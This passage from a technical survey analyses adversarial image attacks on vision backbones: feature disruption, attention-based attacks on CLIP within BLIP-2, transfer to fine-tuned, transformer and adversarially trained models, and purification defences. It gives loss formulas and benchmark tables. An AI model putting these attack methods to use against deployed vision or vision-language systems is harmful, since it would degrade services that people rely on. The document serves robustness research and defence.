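Mei and colleagues give a mathematical argument that the damage must reach the language model. Between the encoder and the language model is a layer that converts patch tokens into the language model's format. If it is linear with weights W, the change it passes on satisfies

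$$\lVert\Delta z_{\text{language}}\rVert\;\ge\;\sigma_{\min}(W)\,\lVert\Delta z_{\text{patch}}\rVert$$

where σ_min(W) is the smallest factor by which the layer can stretch a change. As long as that factor is above zero, no change to the patch tokens can vanish. The result supports the claim that damage carries through, but only as far as the language model's input. A large change in a direction that the language model ignores could still leave the answer the same.

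They also argue that attacking the class token is inefficient against such models, which read only the patch tokens. Under their assumptions, disturbing the class token affects the language model at most about 3/√n as much as an equally strong disturbance of the patch tokens, where n is the number of patches. For CLIP's large model, √n is 16, so the limit is about a fifth. This agrees with the DINOv2 results, in which the patch-token attack was also stronger.

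### Attacking attention

An attacker can also distort how the tokens exchange information. In an attention layer, each token takes a weighted average over all tokens, and the weights in each row of the attention matrix A add up to 1. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, multiply the clean and altered weights of the last layer entry by entry, average the products over the patch tokens, and add up the results from all attention heads h:

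$$L_{\text{att}}=\sum_h\frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\sum_{r,c\ge2}A^{\text{clean}}_{h,r,c}\,A^{\text{adv}}_{h,r,c}$$

N is the number of tokens, and the sums start at 2 to skip the class token. Minimising the loss moves attention away from the tokens that matter most in the clean image. For example, the dot product of the row (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) with itself is 0.54, but with (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) it is 0.18. Unlike a distance from the clean features, this loss usually has a nonzero gradient on the clean image.

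A second loss pushes the final embedding, the encoder's summary of the image, away from its clean value. The published formula adds this distance to a total that the attack minimises, which would keep the embedding close to its clean value, so the sign is probably a misprint. The table shows results for the attention and embedding losses separately and together, with a budget of 8. Captioning uses BLIP-2, which contains the attacked CLIP encoder, and the other two tasks use DINOv2 ViT-S. Depth is scored by root mean square error, so a higher number means a stronger attack.

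| Attack | Captions (CIDEr) | Segmentation (mIoU) | Depth (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 129.1 | 42.0 | 0.49 |
| Attention | 7.9 | 0.8 | 1.50 |
| Embedding | 19.4 | 2.6 | 1.44 |
| Both | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.46 |
| Made for the task | not tested | 1.0 | 2.60 |

The embedding loss did better on classification and retrieval. Silva and colleagues suggest that these tasks depend on the overall meaning of an image, whereas captioning, segmentation and depth estimation depend on how its parts relate. This is plausible, but the two losses differ very little on depth estimation with this backbone.

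The depth results matter more for the task-agnostic claim. By the formula for relative efficiency, the attention attack reaches about 100 per cent on segmentation but only 48 per cent on depth, and 39 per cent on depth with DINOv2 ViT-B. A shared backbone therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature attack will match a task-specific attack on every task. Both attacks still made the depth estimates much worse.

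### Fine-tuning the backbone

The targets so far have kept the backbone frozen, but engineers often fine-tune it, which gives the target different weights from the public model. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) requires an attack on a public encoder to keep working after fine-tuning. It also requires the attacker to control which wrong answer the target gives, which is harder than causing an error of any kind.

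Pulfer and colleagues tested full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction to some of the weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, so it has few adjustable numbers. By an independent count, the settings used here add about 295,000 adjustable numbers to a ViT-B model, equal to 0.35 per cent of its 85 million weights.

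The next table gives the accuracy of tuned ImageNet classifiers on Imagenette, a small part of ImageNet, under attacks computed on the original public models. MAE and MSN are two other backbones, trained on partly hidden images.

| Backbone | Attack | Frozen | LoRA | Fully tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | features | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| DINOv2 | classification loss | 4.4 | 5.0 | 92.0 |
| MAE | features | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
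| MAE | classification loss | 5.9 | 6.1 | 77.1 |
| MSN | features | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |
| MSN | classification loss | 5.1 | 6.0 | 75.7 |

LoRA gave almost no protection, while full tuning prevented most of the damage from both attacks. The fully tuned DINOv2 model scored 92.4 per cent under attack, higher than the frozen model's 90.5 per cent on clean images, so it can't have lost much accuracy. The loss is harder to judge for MAE. The frozen model scored only 71.5 per cent on clean images, and full tuning may have raised that clean score well above the 87.3 per cent the tuned model scored under attack.

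The feature attack also survived tuning less well than the classification attack in every row except the fully tuned DINOv2, where the two were nearly equal. This comparison favours the classification attack because its task was the same as the target's. It doesn't show which attack would work better on a backbone tuned for segmentation.

### A captioner tuned for two million steps

An older test of fine-tuning had a very different result. Ganeshan and colleagues used FDA, which weakens strong activations and strengthens weak ones, to attack the captioner Show-and-Tell. Its backbone started as an Inception-v3 classifier trained on ImageNet, which the captioner's developers then fine-tuned for 2 million steps. The attack used only the original classifier and ran for ten steps with a budget of 8.

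FDA lowered the captioner's CIDEr score from 103.2 to 4.9, while label-based attacks, two versions of PGD and MI-FGSM, left it between 47 and 49. The captioner scored 2.8 on an image of pure white noise, so FDA made the photographs almost as useless to it as noise. The white-noise score is the lowest result one could expect, but it doesn't show how adding faint random noise to a photograph would affect captioning.

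FDA did almost the same damage when Ganeshan and colleagues computed it on the captioner's own tuned backbone, where CIDEr fell from 94.9 to 4.1. An attack designed for captioning lowered CIDEr to 10.8, so FDA's relative efficiency by the later formula was 108 per cent. However, the captioning attack was meant mainly to produce chosen captions, not to do as much damage as possible.

Style transfer showed a similar contrast in a few examples. One early style transfer method searches for an image whose features match a photograph's content and a painting's style. It still gave good results with PGD images, because their features kept the structure of the photograph, but not with FDA images. This test involved no fine-tuning, so it supports only the claim that FDA damages content that PGD leaves intact.

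### Why fine-tuning stopped one attack and not the other

FDA's loss can't fully explain why the attack still worked after fine-tuning. In the captioning test, the label-based attacks also still worked well enough to halve the score, while both kinds of attack largely failed against fully tuned DINOv2. Some other difference between the two set-ups must affect whether the attacks work.

Ganeshan and colleagues mention that the captioner's developers tuned Inception-v3 at a reduced learning rate, which may have kept it close to the public version. How far the weights moved depends on the learning rate as well as the number of steps. With gradients of equal size, 2 million steps at a thousandth of a given rate move the weights no further in total than 2,000 steps at the full rate.

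Architecture is a weaker explanation, because other attacks on transformers have worked even after full tuning. In *Downstream Transfer Attack*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) attacked ViT-B models that they had tuned either fully, with LoRA, or with another kind of adapter. With a budget of 10, an average of more than 90 per cent of the attacks succeeded across three backbones and ten datasets. If this average weights the three tuning methods equally, more than 70 per cent must have succeeded against the fully tuned models, since the rate for each of the other methods can't exceed 100 per cent. Like Pulfer and colleagues, they found that full tuning protected a model better than the other methods did.

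Segment Anything (SAM), a public segmentation model with a transformer encoder, is a second example. In *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025) made adversarial images using only SAM's encoder and tested them on systems built from SAM. One of these, SAM-Road, finds roads in satellite pictures and is apparently their fully tuned example. It found 67.9 per cent of the roads on clean images. A momentum-based attack on the encoder's features, with a budget of 10, lowered this to 34.1 per cent. An attack on the whole of SAM, including its mask-drawing head, lowered it only to 47.1 per cent, probably because the perturbation became fitted to a head that SAM-Road doesn't use.

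Their own method lowered it to 20.0 per cent. It first moves the features towards the average of 40 images from SAM's training data. It then finds groups of four adversarial images whose mixtures are also adversarial, and picks a mixture at random. The aim is to find a whole region of damaging images, because a change in the weights is less likely to make a region harmless than a single image.

The larger perturbation budgets probably explain much of the difference. FDA could change each pixel value by up to 8, and the attacks on tuned transformers by up to 10, while the root mean square change in the DINOv2 test was about 2.6. Pulfer and colleagues found that their attack transferred much better between different foundation models when it distorted the image more.

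The attacked layer may matter as well. Zheng and colleagues measure the cosine similarity averaged over all the tokens in a layer. They start with the first layer and try deeper ones if the similarity stays too high. The most vulnerable layers were the first three in MAE, the seventh to ninth in DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2) and the last two in a backbone trained with labels. The attack that largely failed against a fully tuned MAE had targeted only the last layer. If tuning changes late layers more than early ones, the last layer was a poor target for this backbone.

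Finally, a faint perturbation may fit the original weights too closely. Belousov and colleagues lowered DINOv2's retrieval score from 84.5 to 0.5 by minimising feature similarity with a budget of 3. Flipping the attacked images horizontally restored the score to 82.0. SIA's images, which were optimised to survive such transformations, still kept the score down to 4.0 after flipping. The full-tuning test on DINOv2 used plain PGD, so a more robust perturbation of the same size might have worked better.

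## Vision transformers and other unrelated architectures

A convolutional surrogate and a transformer target have less in common than most of the pairs discussed so far, so attacks between them are a harder test of the claim that networks compute similar features. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* that class information near a network's output is often specific to one model, whereas middle-layer features are more generic. This is the usual reason for expecting feature attacks to transfer. If they are right, an attack on a ResNet's features should lose less strength against a transformer than a label-based attack does.

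### How a transformer processes an image

A standard vision transformer (ViT) of the base size handles an image of 224 by 224 pixels as follows.

1. It cuts the image into a grid of 14 by 14 patches, each 16 pixels wide. With three colours per pixel, a patch has 768 values.
2. It multiplies each patch by a learned matrix to get a token, a list of 768 features, and adds a learned vector for the patch's position. It also adds a class token that belongs to no patch.
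3. It normalises each token, lets the tokens exchange information through attention, and adds the result to the tokens.
4. It normalises each token again, passes it separately through a small two-layer network, and adds the result to the token.
5. It repeats the third and fourth steps until it has done them 12 times. A classification head then reads the class token, or a segmentation head reads the patch tokens.

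For attention, each token produces three shorter lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that token i gives to token j is

$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)}$$

where d is the length of a query. Token i then receives the average of all the values, weighted by A. Suppose there are three tokens and the scaled products of query and key are 2, 1 and 0. The weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If an attacker changes the products to 0, 1 and 2, the token draws mostly on a different part of the picture, even if no value has changed. A convolutional filter, by contrast, combines its inputs with the same weights for every image.

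Arranging the 196 patch tokens in their grid, with the 768 features as channels, gives an array with the same shape as a convolutional feature map, but the values mean something different. In VGG-16, a channel measures how strongly one filter's pattern occurs at each location, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. A transformer's token is a running total of what every block has added, and its features can be negative.

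This matters most for FDA, as an independent argument shows. Suppose someone reversed the sign of every feature in the running total, by negating everything that the patches, positions and blocks add to it, and also negated the learned scales in the normalisation layers. The network would give exactly the same answers. But FDA weakens the features above the mean at each position and strengthens those below it. These two groups would swap, so the loss would change sign and FDA would do the opposite of what it did before. High values in the running total therefore can't be a reliable sign of support for the prediction. FDA would make more sense on the hidden units of the small network in the fourth step, which usually cut off most negative values.

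Reversing the signs of the features doesn't affect the other losses. The standard deviation that DR reduces and the distance from the clean features stay the same, and in the Feature Importance-aware and Neuron Attribution-based Attacks, the gradients change sign along with the features. DR has a different weakness here, because layer normalisation cancels a uniform shrinking of the features inside each block.

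### From ResNet-50 to four transformers

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* tests many attacks on both kinds of target with the same protocol. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs that each target misclassified. The attacks used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a budget of 16 and ten steps. ViT is the plain design described above. The other three transformers use ideas from convolutional networks: PiT shrinks its token grid by pooling, Visformer uses convolutions in its early layers, and Swin merges tokens and limits attention to small windows.

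| Target | MI-FGSM (label-based) | ILA | Feature Importance-aware | Neuron Attribution-based | Random Patch | Blackbox Feature-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57.9 | 68.7 | 71.2 | 61.6 | 85.8 | 94.1 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 53.4 | 64.6 | 65.8 | 58.6 | 86.0 | 92.3 |
| Inception-v3 | 37.4 | 33.4 | 40.2 | 38.2 | 76.3 | 84.8 |
| ViT | 14.5 | 12.8 | 12.6 | 19.5 | 35.9 | 52.7 |
| PiT | 22.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 29.6 | 47.5 | 73.2 |
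| Visformer and Swin (average) | 27.2 | 32.0 | 33.2 | 37.8 | 62.8 | 84.1 |

The older feature attacks give little support to the prediction. The Feature Importance-aware Attack beat MI-FGSM by 12 to 13 points on VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2 but fell behind it on ViT and PiT. ILA also lost its lead on the transformers, and the refinement of ILA that learns its direction from every step of the first attack did even worse, with 8.3 per cent on ViT. Only the Neuron Attribution-based Attack had a larger lead over MI-FGSM on the transformers than on the convolutional networks. It was also the least effective of the three older attacks on the surrogate, ResNet-50, with 84.7 per cent, so its images may fit the surrogate less closely.

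The error rate includes images that the target would get wrong without any attack. These probably account for a small share of ViT's errors. Its error rate was only 7.5 per cent under I-FGSM, the weakest label-based attack in the comparison, and is unlikely to be higher on clean images.

The two newer attacks show that the difference between convolution and attention doesn't set a fixed limit on transfer. The Blackbox Feature-driven Attack, which builds on the Feature Importance-aware Attack, raised the rate on ViT from 12.6 to 52.7 per cent. It is designed to favour features that other networks share, so this result is consistent with a ResNet and a transformer having some features in common.

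However, label-based attacks have improved just as much. The one that averages gradients over many random transformations and perturbations fooled ViT on 90.6 per cent of images, also with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, so an attack can fool a transformer without a loss on features. Attacking several surrogates at once also helps. A basic label-based attack on four convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, fooled ViT on 32.2 per cent of images and Swin on 65.3 per cent, compared with 14.5 and 28.1 per cent for MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone. The added surrogates have no attention layers, so the improvement probably comes from the perturbation fitting ResNet-50 less closely.

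In every column, plain ViT was the hardest target, and Visformer and Swin were on average the easiest of the transformers. This is consistent with convolutional parts making a transformer's features more like a ResNet's. But the four transformers also differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

The benchmark's comparison of feature losses doesn't include DR or FDA, so none of these rates can stand in for theirs. All the feature attacks in the table also depend on a label. Zhao and colleagues leave DR and FDA out of their "feature disruption" category too, which consists of TAP, the Activation Attack, ILA, the Feature Importance-aware Attack, and the Neuron Attribution-based Attack.

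### Generators trained on features

The benchmark includes generators trained with label-free losses. Nakka and Salzmann's generator pushes a classifier's middle-layer features away from their clean values. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-Supervised Vision Transformer Features* instead uses two transformers trained without labels, DINO and MAE, and lowers the cosine similarity between clean and altered features in both. The baseline is CDA, whose loss depends on a classifier's output. The next table gives error rates with a budget of 16.

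| Target | CDA | Nakka and Salzmann | DINO and MAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 97.1 | 99.6 | 68.0 |
| VGG-16 | 99.2 | 99.8 | 90.3 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 90.5 |
| Inception-v3 | 95.9 | 98.8 | 89.3 |
| ViT | 38.3 | 53.5 | 56.3 |
| PiT | 44.6 | 69.7 | 36.5 |
| Visformer | 91.6 | 98.4 | 66.1 |
| Swin | 68.7 | 94.1 | 53.1 |

Nakka and Salzmann's generator is the benchmark's best evidence for Zhao and colleagues' prediction. It beat CDA by at most three points on the convolutional networks but by 7 to 25 points on the transformers. Part of this contrast arises because CDA already fooled the convolutional networks on nearly every image, which left little room for improvement. The comparison also assumes that both generators were trained with the same surrogate, presumably ResNet-50, the benchmark's default.

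Attacks built on transformer features transferred well to convolutional networks, with error rates of about 90 per cent on three of the four targets. They were less effective against other transformers. The generator trained on DINO and MAE beat Nakka and Salzmann's by less than three points on ViT and trailed it by 32 to 41 points on the other three transformers. So a surrogate with the target's architecture isn't necessarily the better choice, although the two generators also differ in their loss functions and in how their surrogates were trained.

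Attacks with the same budget can also distort an image by different amounts. Zhao and colleagues found that almost all the transfer attacks they tested were more visible than PGD at the same budget, by five measures of image quality. A generator that distorts the picture more could fool any network more often, whether or not the networks share features.

### Attacks designed for transformers

Several attacks exploit the structure of transformers. The one most like DR is the Feature Diversity Adversarial Perturbation attack, which uses a label-free objective to make the features in a transformer's middle layers less diverse. Tokens already tend to become more alike with depth, and the attack speeds this up.

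A small example, not from the benchmark, shows how this differs from flattening. The example has two tokens, with features (4, 0) and (0, 4).

- Halving every feature's distance from the overall mean gives (3, 1) and (1, 3). Layer normalisation turns these into (1, −1) and (−1, 1), exactly what it gives for the clean tokens.
- Replacing the second token with a copy of the first gives (4, 0) and (4, 0). The standard deviation of the four values hasn't changed, so DR's loss would register no progress. But the next layer can no longer tell the two patches apart. Layer normalisation can't restore the difference, because it treats each token separately.

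Other methods keep the label-based loss and change how the gradient flows back through the transformer. Pay No Attention and PatchOut treats the attention weights as constants when it computes the gradient, and perturbs only a random selection of patches at each step. Token Gradient Regularization scales down the gradients and removes the most extreme ones. These methods aren't feature disruption attacks as defined here, but they are the closest label-based comparison because the benchmark doesn't report plain MI-FGSM from ViT. The table gives error rates with ViT as the surrogate and a budget of 16.

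| Target | Pay No Attention and PatchOut (label-based) | Token Gradient Regularization (label-based) | Feature Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 69.3 | 80.3 | 66.4 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 62.7 | 76.1 | 58.2 |
| Inception-v3 | 53.9 | 61.4 | 49.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 47.3 | 57.9 | 40.4 |
| PiT | 55.8 | 61.3 | 42.0 |
| Visformer | 58.7 | 69.2 | 46.2 |
| Swin | 64.2 | 75.1 | 51.1 |

The feature attack transfers to convolutional networks, but it trails both label-based methods, Pay No Attention and PatchOut, on every target. The gap is 3 to 7 points on the convolutional networks and 12 to 14 points on the transformers, the opposite of what one would expect if the attack worked by exploiting a weakness that all transformers share.

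An attack that disturbs both attention and token embeddings fooled its ViT surrogate on 99.9 per cent of images and VGG-16 on 87.0 per cent, but MobileNet-v2 on only 36.7 per cent and Swin on 8.4 per cent. The gap between VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2 is so unlike the other results that it needs an independent check.

VGG-16 seems easy to fool with any surrogate. In eight of the benchmark's ten attacks computed on transformers, it made more errors than PiT, Visformer or Swin, but ResNet-50 made fewer errors than Swin in nine of the ten. A network's sensitivity to perturbations can therefore matter more than whether it uses convolutions or attention.

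*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compares a broader range of surrogates. Its benchmark, TA-Bench, uses each of ten networks as both surrogate and target. Five are convolutional, four are transformers, and one is an MLP-Mixer, which combines patches with fixed learned weights instead of attention. The attacks run for 100 steps with a perturbation budget of 8, on 5,000 photographs that all ten networks classify correctly.

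Li and colleagues found that transformers generally make better surrogates than traditional convolutional networks for attacks that modify the loss or the gradient computation. This group includes FDA, ILA, the Feature Importance-aware and Neuron Attribution-based Attacks, and the feature-distance attack by Naseer and colleagues. It also includes attacks that use only the final layers, so the finding may not hold for every feature loss. Still, it is a practical reason to question the common use of VGG-16 or a ResNet as the surrogate for feature attacks.

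TA-Bench also shows why weak baselines are a problem. I-FGSM from ResNet-50 left the target models with an average accuracy of 87.79 per cent. Li and colleagues also tested an attack that combined several random changes to the input with an improved form of momentum, and average accuracy was 42.42 per cent across all surrogates. They recommend testing new losses on top of this stronger procedure, because an advantage over a basic attack may disappear once both attacks use it. MI-FGSM, the baseline in the ResNet-50 table, is closer to the basic attack than to the stronger procedure.

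### Transfer among 18 transformers

If architecture were the main obstacle to transfer, perturbations should pass easily between vision transformers. Pulfer and colleagues tested this with 18 public foundation models from seven pretraining families: DINO, DINOv2, iBOT, MAE, MSN, CAE and I-JEPA. All are ViTs with patches 14 or 16 pixels wide, and they range from 21 million to more than a billion weights. The DINOv2 models were trained on a larger dataset that includes ImageNet, and the others were trained on ImageNet itself.

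For each backbone, Pulfer and colleagues trained one head for classification and one for segmentation. They then computed perturbations on every backbone and tested them on all 18, which gives 306 pairings of different source and target models. They measured the damage by relative efficiency, averaged over the two tasks.

Transfer between different backbones was rare and followed no clear pattern. DINO and MSN models were the most susceptible. Perturbations were more likely to transfer between models of different sizes from the same family, but not consistently. By an independent count, only 32 of the 306 combinations are within a family, so most of them test the harder case of transfer between families.

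These backbones have the same basic architecture and much the same training images, but their training objectives differ. For example, MAE learns to reconstruct hidden patches, while DINO trains one network to match another's output on different views of a picture. The objective may affect the features enough to stop a perturbation from transferring, though the irregular results within families show that it isn't the only cause.

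The feature loss made no obvious difference to transfer. The task-agnostic attack and the task-specific ones all transferred only moderately, and none overcame the differences between model families. This counts against the idea that attacking features is enough to make a perturbation general. But Pulfer and colleagues attacked the backbone's final features, which may be too specific to one model, and used PGD without the transformations that help other attacks transfer.

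The perturbations were also much fainter than those in the ResNet-50 tests, which could explain much of the difference from the best ResNet-50 to ViT results. The matrix includes no convolutional backbones, so it can't show whether transfer from a ResNet to these models would be even rarer.

### Detectors and segmenters that use transformers

An attack that succeeds on a transformer classifier won't necessarily succeed on a transformer-based detector or segmenter. But in the tests by Jeong and colleagues discussed earlier, a baseline generator trained on features cut the mIoU of both the transformer-based SegFormer and the convolutional DeepLabv3+ by about two thirds. The transformer-based DETR also lost a larger share of its mAP than the convolutional Faster R-CNN did.

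The DETR result is weaker evidence of transfer to transformers than it looks, because DETR usually applies its transformer to features from a ResNet backbone. An attack can therefore succeed by damaging those convolutional features before attention plays any part. SegFormer is a better test because its backbone is itself a transformer. The baseline appears to be the generator by Zhang, Li and colleagues. If it is, and if it used one of their surrogates, the perturbation transferred from a convolutional classifier to a transformer segmenter. However, SegFormer has some convolutional traits, since it shrinks its token grid in stages and includes small convolutions. These make it more like Swin and Visformer than plain ViT, which was the hardest target in the classification tests.

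Segment Anything (SAM), whose encoder is close to a plain ViT, would be a more demanding target. The attacks on it described so far don't test transfer from an unrelated network. Pulfer and colleagues computed their perturbation on SAM's own encoder, and Qin and colleagues used that encoder to attack systems built from SAM. A black-box test could use adversarial images computed on ResNet-50 or DINOv2, and compare a feature attack, a label-based attack and random noise at the same perturbation budget. It would have to account for image size, because SAM normally works on images 1,024 pixels wide. A perturbation computed at 224 pixels would have to be enlarged more than fourfold, which could weaken it regardless of how similar the networks' features are.

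## Adversarially trained and purified targets

Most of the targets so far had no defence. A defender can make a feature attack harder by training the network on adversarial images or by cleaning each image before it reaches the network.

### How adversarial training protects features

Adversarial training repeats two steps:

1. Attack the network in its current state. For each training photograph, search within a budget for the perturbation that raises the loss most.
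2. Keep the correct labels for the altered photographs, and adjust the network's weights θ to lower the loss on them.

In symbols, the training looks for

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where E is the average over the training set.

Adversarial training should blunt a feature attack, because it favours features that small pixel changes can't move far. Suppose one unit adds up 1,000 pixel values with weights of 0.01 or −0.01, and another adds up four with weights of 0.5 or −0.5. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 2 can shift the first unit's output by 20 but the second's by only 4. If both units respond equally strongly to an object, the training pushes the network to rely on the second.

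How robust the network becomes depends on the attack in the first step:

- Single-step training uses FGSM. The network can learn to recognise the FGSM pattern, or shape its gradient so that one large step goes astray, and still fail against longer attacks.
- Ensemble training adds single-step images computed on other networks. In model names such as Inception-v3-ens3, the number refers to these other networks, and the target is still a single network.
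- Multi-step training uses PGD, so the network has to withstand a much more thorough search.

Multi-step training adds computing time and lowers accuracy. *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2020) reports that PGD training with a budget of 2 lowers a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76 to 64 per cent. Most transfer tests allow the attacker a budget of 16, eight times the budget used to train this model.

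### FDA with full access to the target

Ganeshan and colleagues ran FDA directly on four Inception-type models with single-step or ensemble adversarial training. With a perturbation budget of 8 and five steps, it fooled them on 99.7 to 100 per cent of images. PGD-ML, which attacks the network's own top label, also fooled them on 91 to 99 per cent, so these models offer little resistance to any multi-step attack by someone with full knowledge of them. All 12 published numbers are the same for the two ensemble-trained models, which suggests a copying error.

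FDA was less effective against adversarial logit pairing, which penalizes any difference between the logits of a clean image and those of its adversarial version. The table gives the fooling rate and OLNR, the average rank of the original prediction after the attack.

| Budget and measure | PGD-ML | PGD-CW | PGD-LL | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, fooling rate (per cent) | 85.0 | 87.2 | 51.1 | 80.0 |
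| 8, OLNR | 77.6 | 11.1 | 14.9 | 81.7 |
| 16, fooling rate (per cent) | 97.0 | 98.3 | 64.6 | 94.3 |
| 16, OLNR | 302.0 | 15.0 | 25.7 | 241.4 |

FDA fooled this model less often than two of the PGD variants at both budgets. This contradicts the paper's claim that FDA "consistently outperforms" other attacks even on adversarially trained models.

With a budget of 8, FDA pushed the original answer down to about 82nd place, compared with 630th on the Inception-v3 with single-step training. That fits the idea that stronger training protects the features as well as the label. However, PGD-ML's figure also fell between the two models, from 282 to 78, and they may differ in more than their training. Logit pairing is also a poor proxy for strong multi-step training, since PGD-CW fooled the model on 87 per cent of images at half the usual budget.

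### Transfer to early robust models

Attackers without access to the target found even early robust models much harder to fool. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the Neuron Attribution-based Attack, tested five of these models with a perturbation budget of 16. The table averages attack success rates over the two models with single-step training and the three with ensemble training.

| Attack | Inception-v3 → single-step | Inception-v3 → ensemble | ResNet-152 → single-step | ResNet-152 → ensemble |
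|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 21.1 | 13.5 | 25.8 | 20.6 |
| Feature distance | 22.7 | 8.4 | 34.9 | 17.7 |
| FDA | 15.8 | 5.9 | 47.1 | 21.0 |
| Feature Importance-aware | 52.1 | 31.0 | 58.2 | 41.1 |
| Neuron Attribution-based | 62.1 | 44.3 | 68.0 | 55.8 |

The two label-guided attacks at the bottom kept a clear lead over MI-FGSM. The two label-free attacks, feature distance and FDA, had no real advantage over it left against ensemble training. This matters for the claim that feature disruption attacks are task-agnostic, which depends on the label-free attacks.

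The surrogate again made a large difference. When Wang and colleagues computed the Feature Importance-aware Attack on VGG-16, it fooled the same five kinds of model on an average of 83.3 per cent of images, compared with 64.8 per cent for DIM. They masked 10 per cent of the pixels when attacking robust models instead of the usual 30, a choice guided by an experiment that included two of the five targets. To use this setting, a real attacker would have to guess that the target was robust. They left feature distance and FDA out of their table because of "bad performance".

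That judgement may be too harsh on the feature-distance attack, which also works better when its images are made using VGG-16. In the 2020 tests by Naseer and colleagues, it reduced the accuracy of an Inception-v3 with single-step adversarial training to 25.9 per cent, while DIM reduced it to 35.8. DIM was stronger on two ensemble-trained models, leaving them at 31.8 and 53.7 per cent, compared with 40.2 and 58.0 under the feature-distance attack. But the feature-distance attack pushed the correct label out of the top five more often on all three models. It cut an undefended Inception-v3 to 5.3 per cent accuracy, so the early defences helped against distorted features.

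### Transfer to multi-step models

Wang and colleagues tested only early robust models, which is still common practice. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), which presents a new label-based attack, uses four early Inception models as its adversarially trained targets. *RobustBlack* (2024) tests black-box attacks on a ResNet-50 with multi-step training, but none of its nine transfer attacks is a feature attack.

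Zhang and colleagues ran the clearest test of feature attacks on a PGD-trained model. They used Inception-v3 as the surrogate and added the same two input transformations to every attack. The Neuron Attribution-based Attack succeeded on 46.8 per cent of images, the Feature Importance-aware Attack on 44.9, MI-FGSM on 42.6, feature distance on 41.8 and FDA on 41.5. The gap between the highest and lowest success rates was 5.3 percentage points, compared with 39 on the undefended Inception-v4.

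Many of the images counted as successful attacks are probably ones that the model gets wrong anyway. A ResNet-50 with 64 per cent accuracy misclassifies 36 per cent of ordinary, unattacked ImageNet photographs. The photographs in this test may be easier, since the surrogates classified nearly all of them correctly, so the exact share is unknown. FDA may have caused few of the errors, and the model's score on the clean images would show whether that is so.

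The 2026 benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* shows the same pattern on an adversarially trained model, though this model's training may not have been multi-step. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, MI-FGSM caused an error rate of 40.6 per cent. The Neuron Attribution-based Attack reached 40.3 per cent and the Feature Importance-aware Attack 41.1, which is three images fewer and five more than MI-FGSM out of 1,000. The newer Blackbox Feature-driven Attack, which did well against transformers, reached 44.6 per cent, only 6.2 points above the weakest attack in the benchmark.

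Some attacks still fooled the model, however. The label-based attack that averages gradients over many random transformations and perturbations reached 60.9 per cent. A method that fine-tunes the surrogate to bring its gradients closer to those of the image distribution reached 70.8 per cent, more than any feature loss in the comparison.

An attacker can also use a robust network as the surrogate. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 convolutional and transformer models and found that perturbations from the adversarially trained models transferred better than those from the standard ones. A defender who publishes a robust model may therefore be helping attackers. The study apparently used PGD and another attack on the classifier's output, so it doesn't show whether a feature loss would gain as much. None of the tests on robust models described here includes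 DR.

### Cleaning the image first

Simple image processing takes less compute than retraining and requires no knowledge of the task. Ganeshan and colleagues tested eight such methods, processing the images before Inception-ResNet-v2 classified them. The attacks used a perturbation budget of 16 and ten steps. The attacker knew the classifier but apparently didn't account for the processing. PGD-ML was the strongest of the three PGD variants in every case.

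| Cleaning step | Fooling rate, PGD-ML | Fooling rate, FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 81.9 | 98.2 |
| JPEG compression | 79.8 | 96.2 |
| Gaussian blur | 81.9 | 92.9 |
| Fewer brightness levels | 73.9 | 91.8 |
| Median filter | 50.4 | 70.9 |
| Bilateral filter (blurs but keeps edges) | 54.5 | 70.2 |
| Quilting (rebuilds the image from clean patches) | 38.4 | 56.6 |
| Total variation minimisation (removes fine detail) | 39.0 | 55.7 |

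FDA led by 11 to 20 points throughout. A label-based perturbation may only just cross the decision boundary, so a little blurring moves the image back across it, while FDA pushes the features much further.

The order reversed when the images also had to transfer to another network. When Zhang and colleagues used Inception-v3 as the surrogate, FDA succeeded on 37.0 per cent of images after JPEG-based compression, compared with 62.5 per cent for MI-FGSM and 83.2 per cent for the Neuron Attribution-based Attack. After random resizing and padding, the figures were 16.3, 22.4 and 46.8 per cent. Inception-v3 had also been a poor surrogate for FDA against undefended networks, but an image that survives compression on a known network may still fail to fool an unknown one.

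*Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation* (2025) found that purifying images with JPEG compression, Gaussian filtering or random resizing defended poorly against transferred adversarial images and lowered accuracy on clean ones.

### A purifier that learns from feature attacks

Naseer and colleagues turned their own feature-distance attack into a defence. Their Neural Representation Purifier (NRP) is a network that takes in a possibly altered image and puts out a cleaned one. Its training repeats three steps:

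1. Use the feature-distance attack to distort the VGG features of a clean photograph x. Call the result x′.
2. Pass x′ through the purifier P.
3. Update P so that its output resembles x again.

The loss in the last step has three parts:

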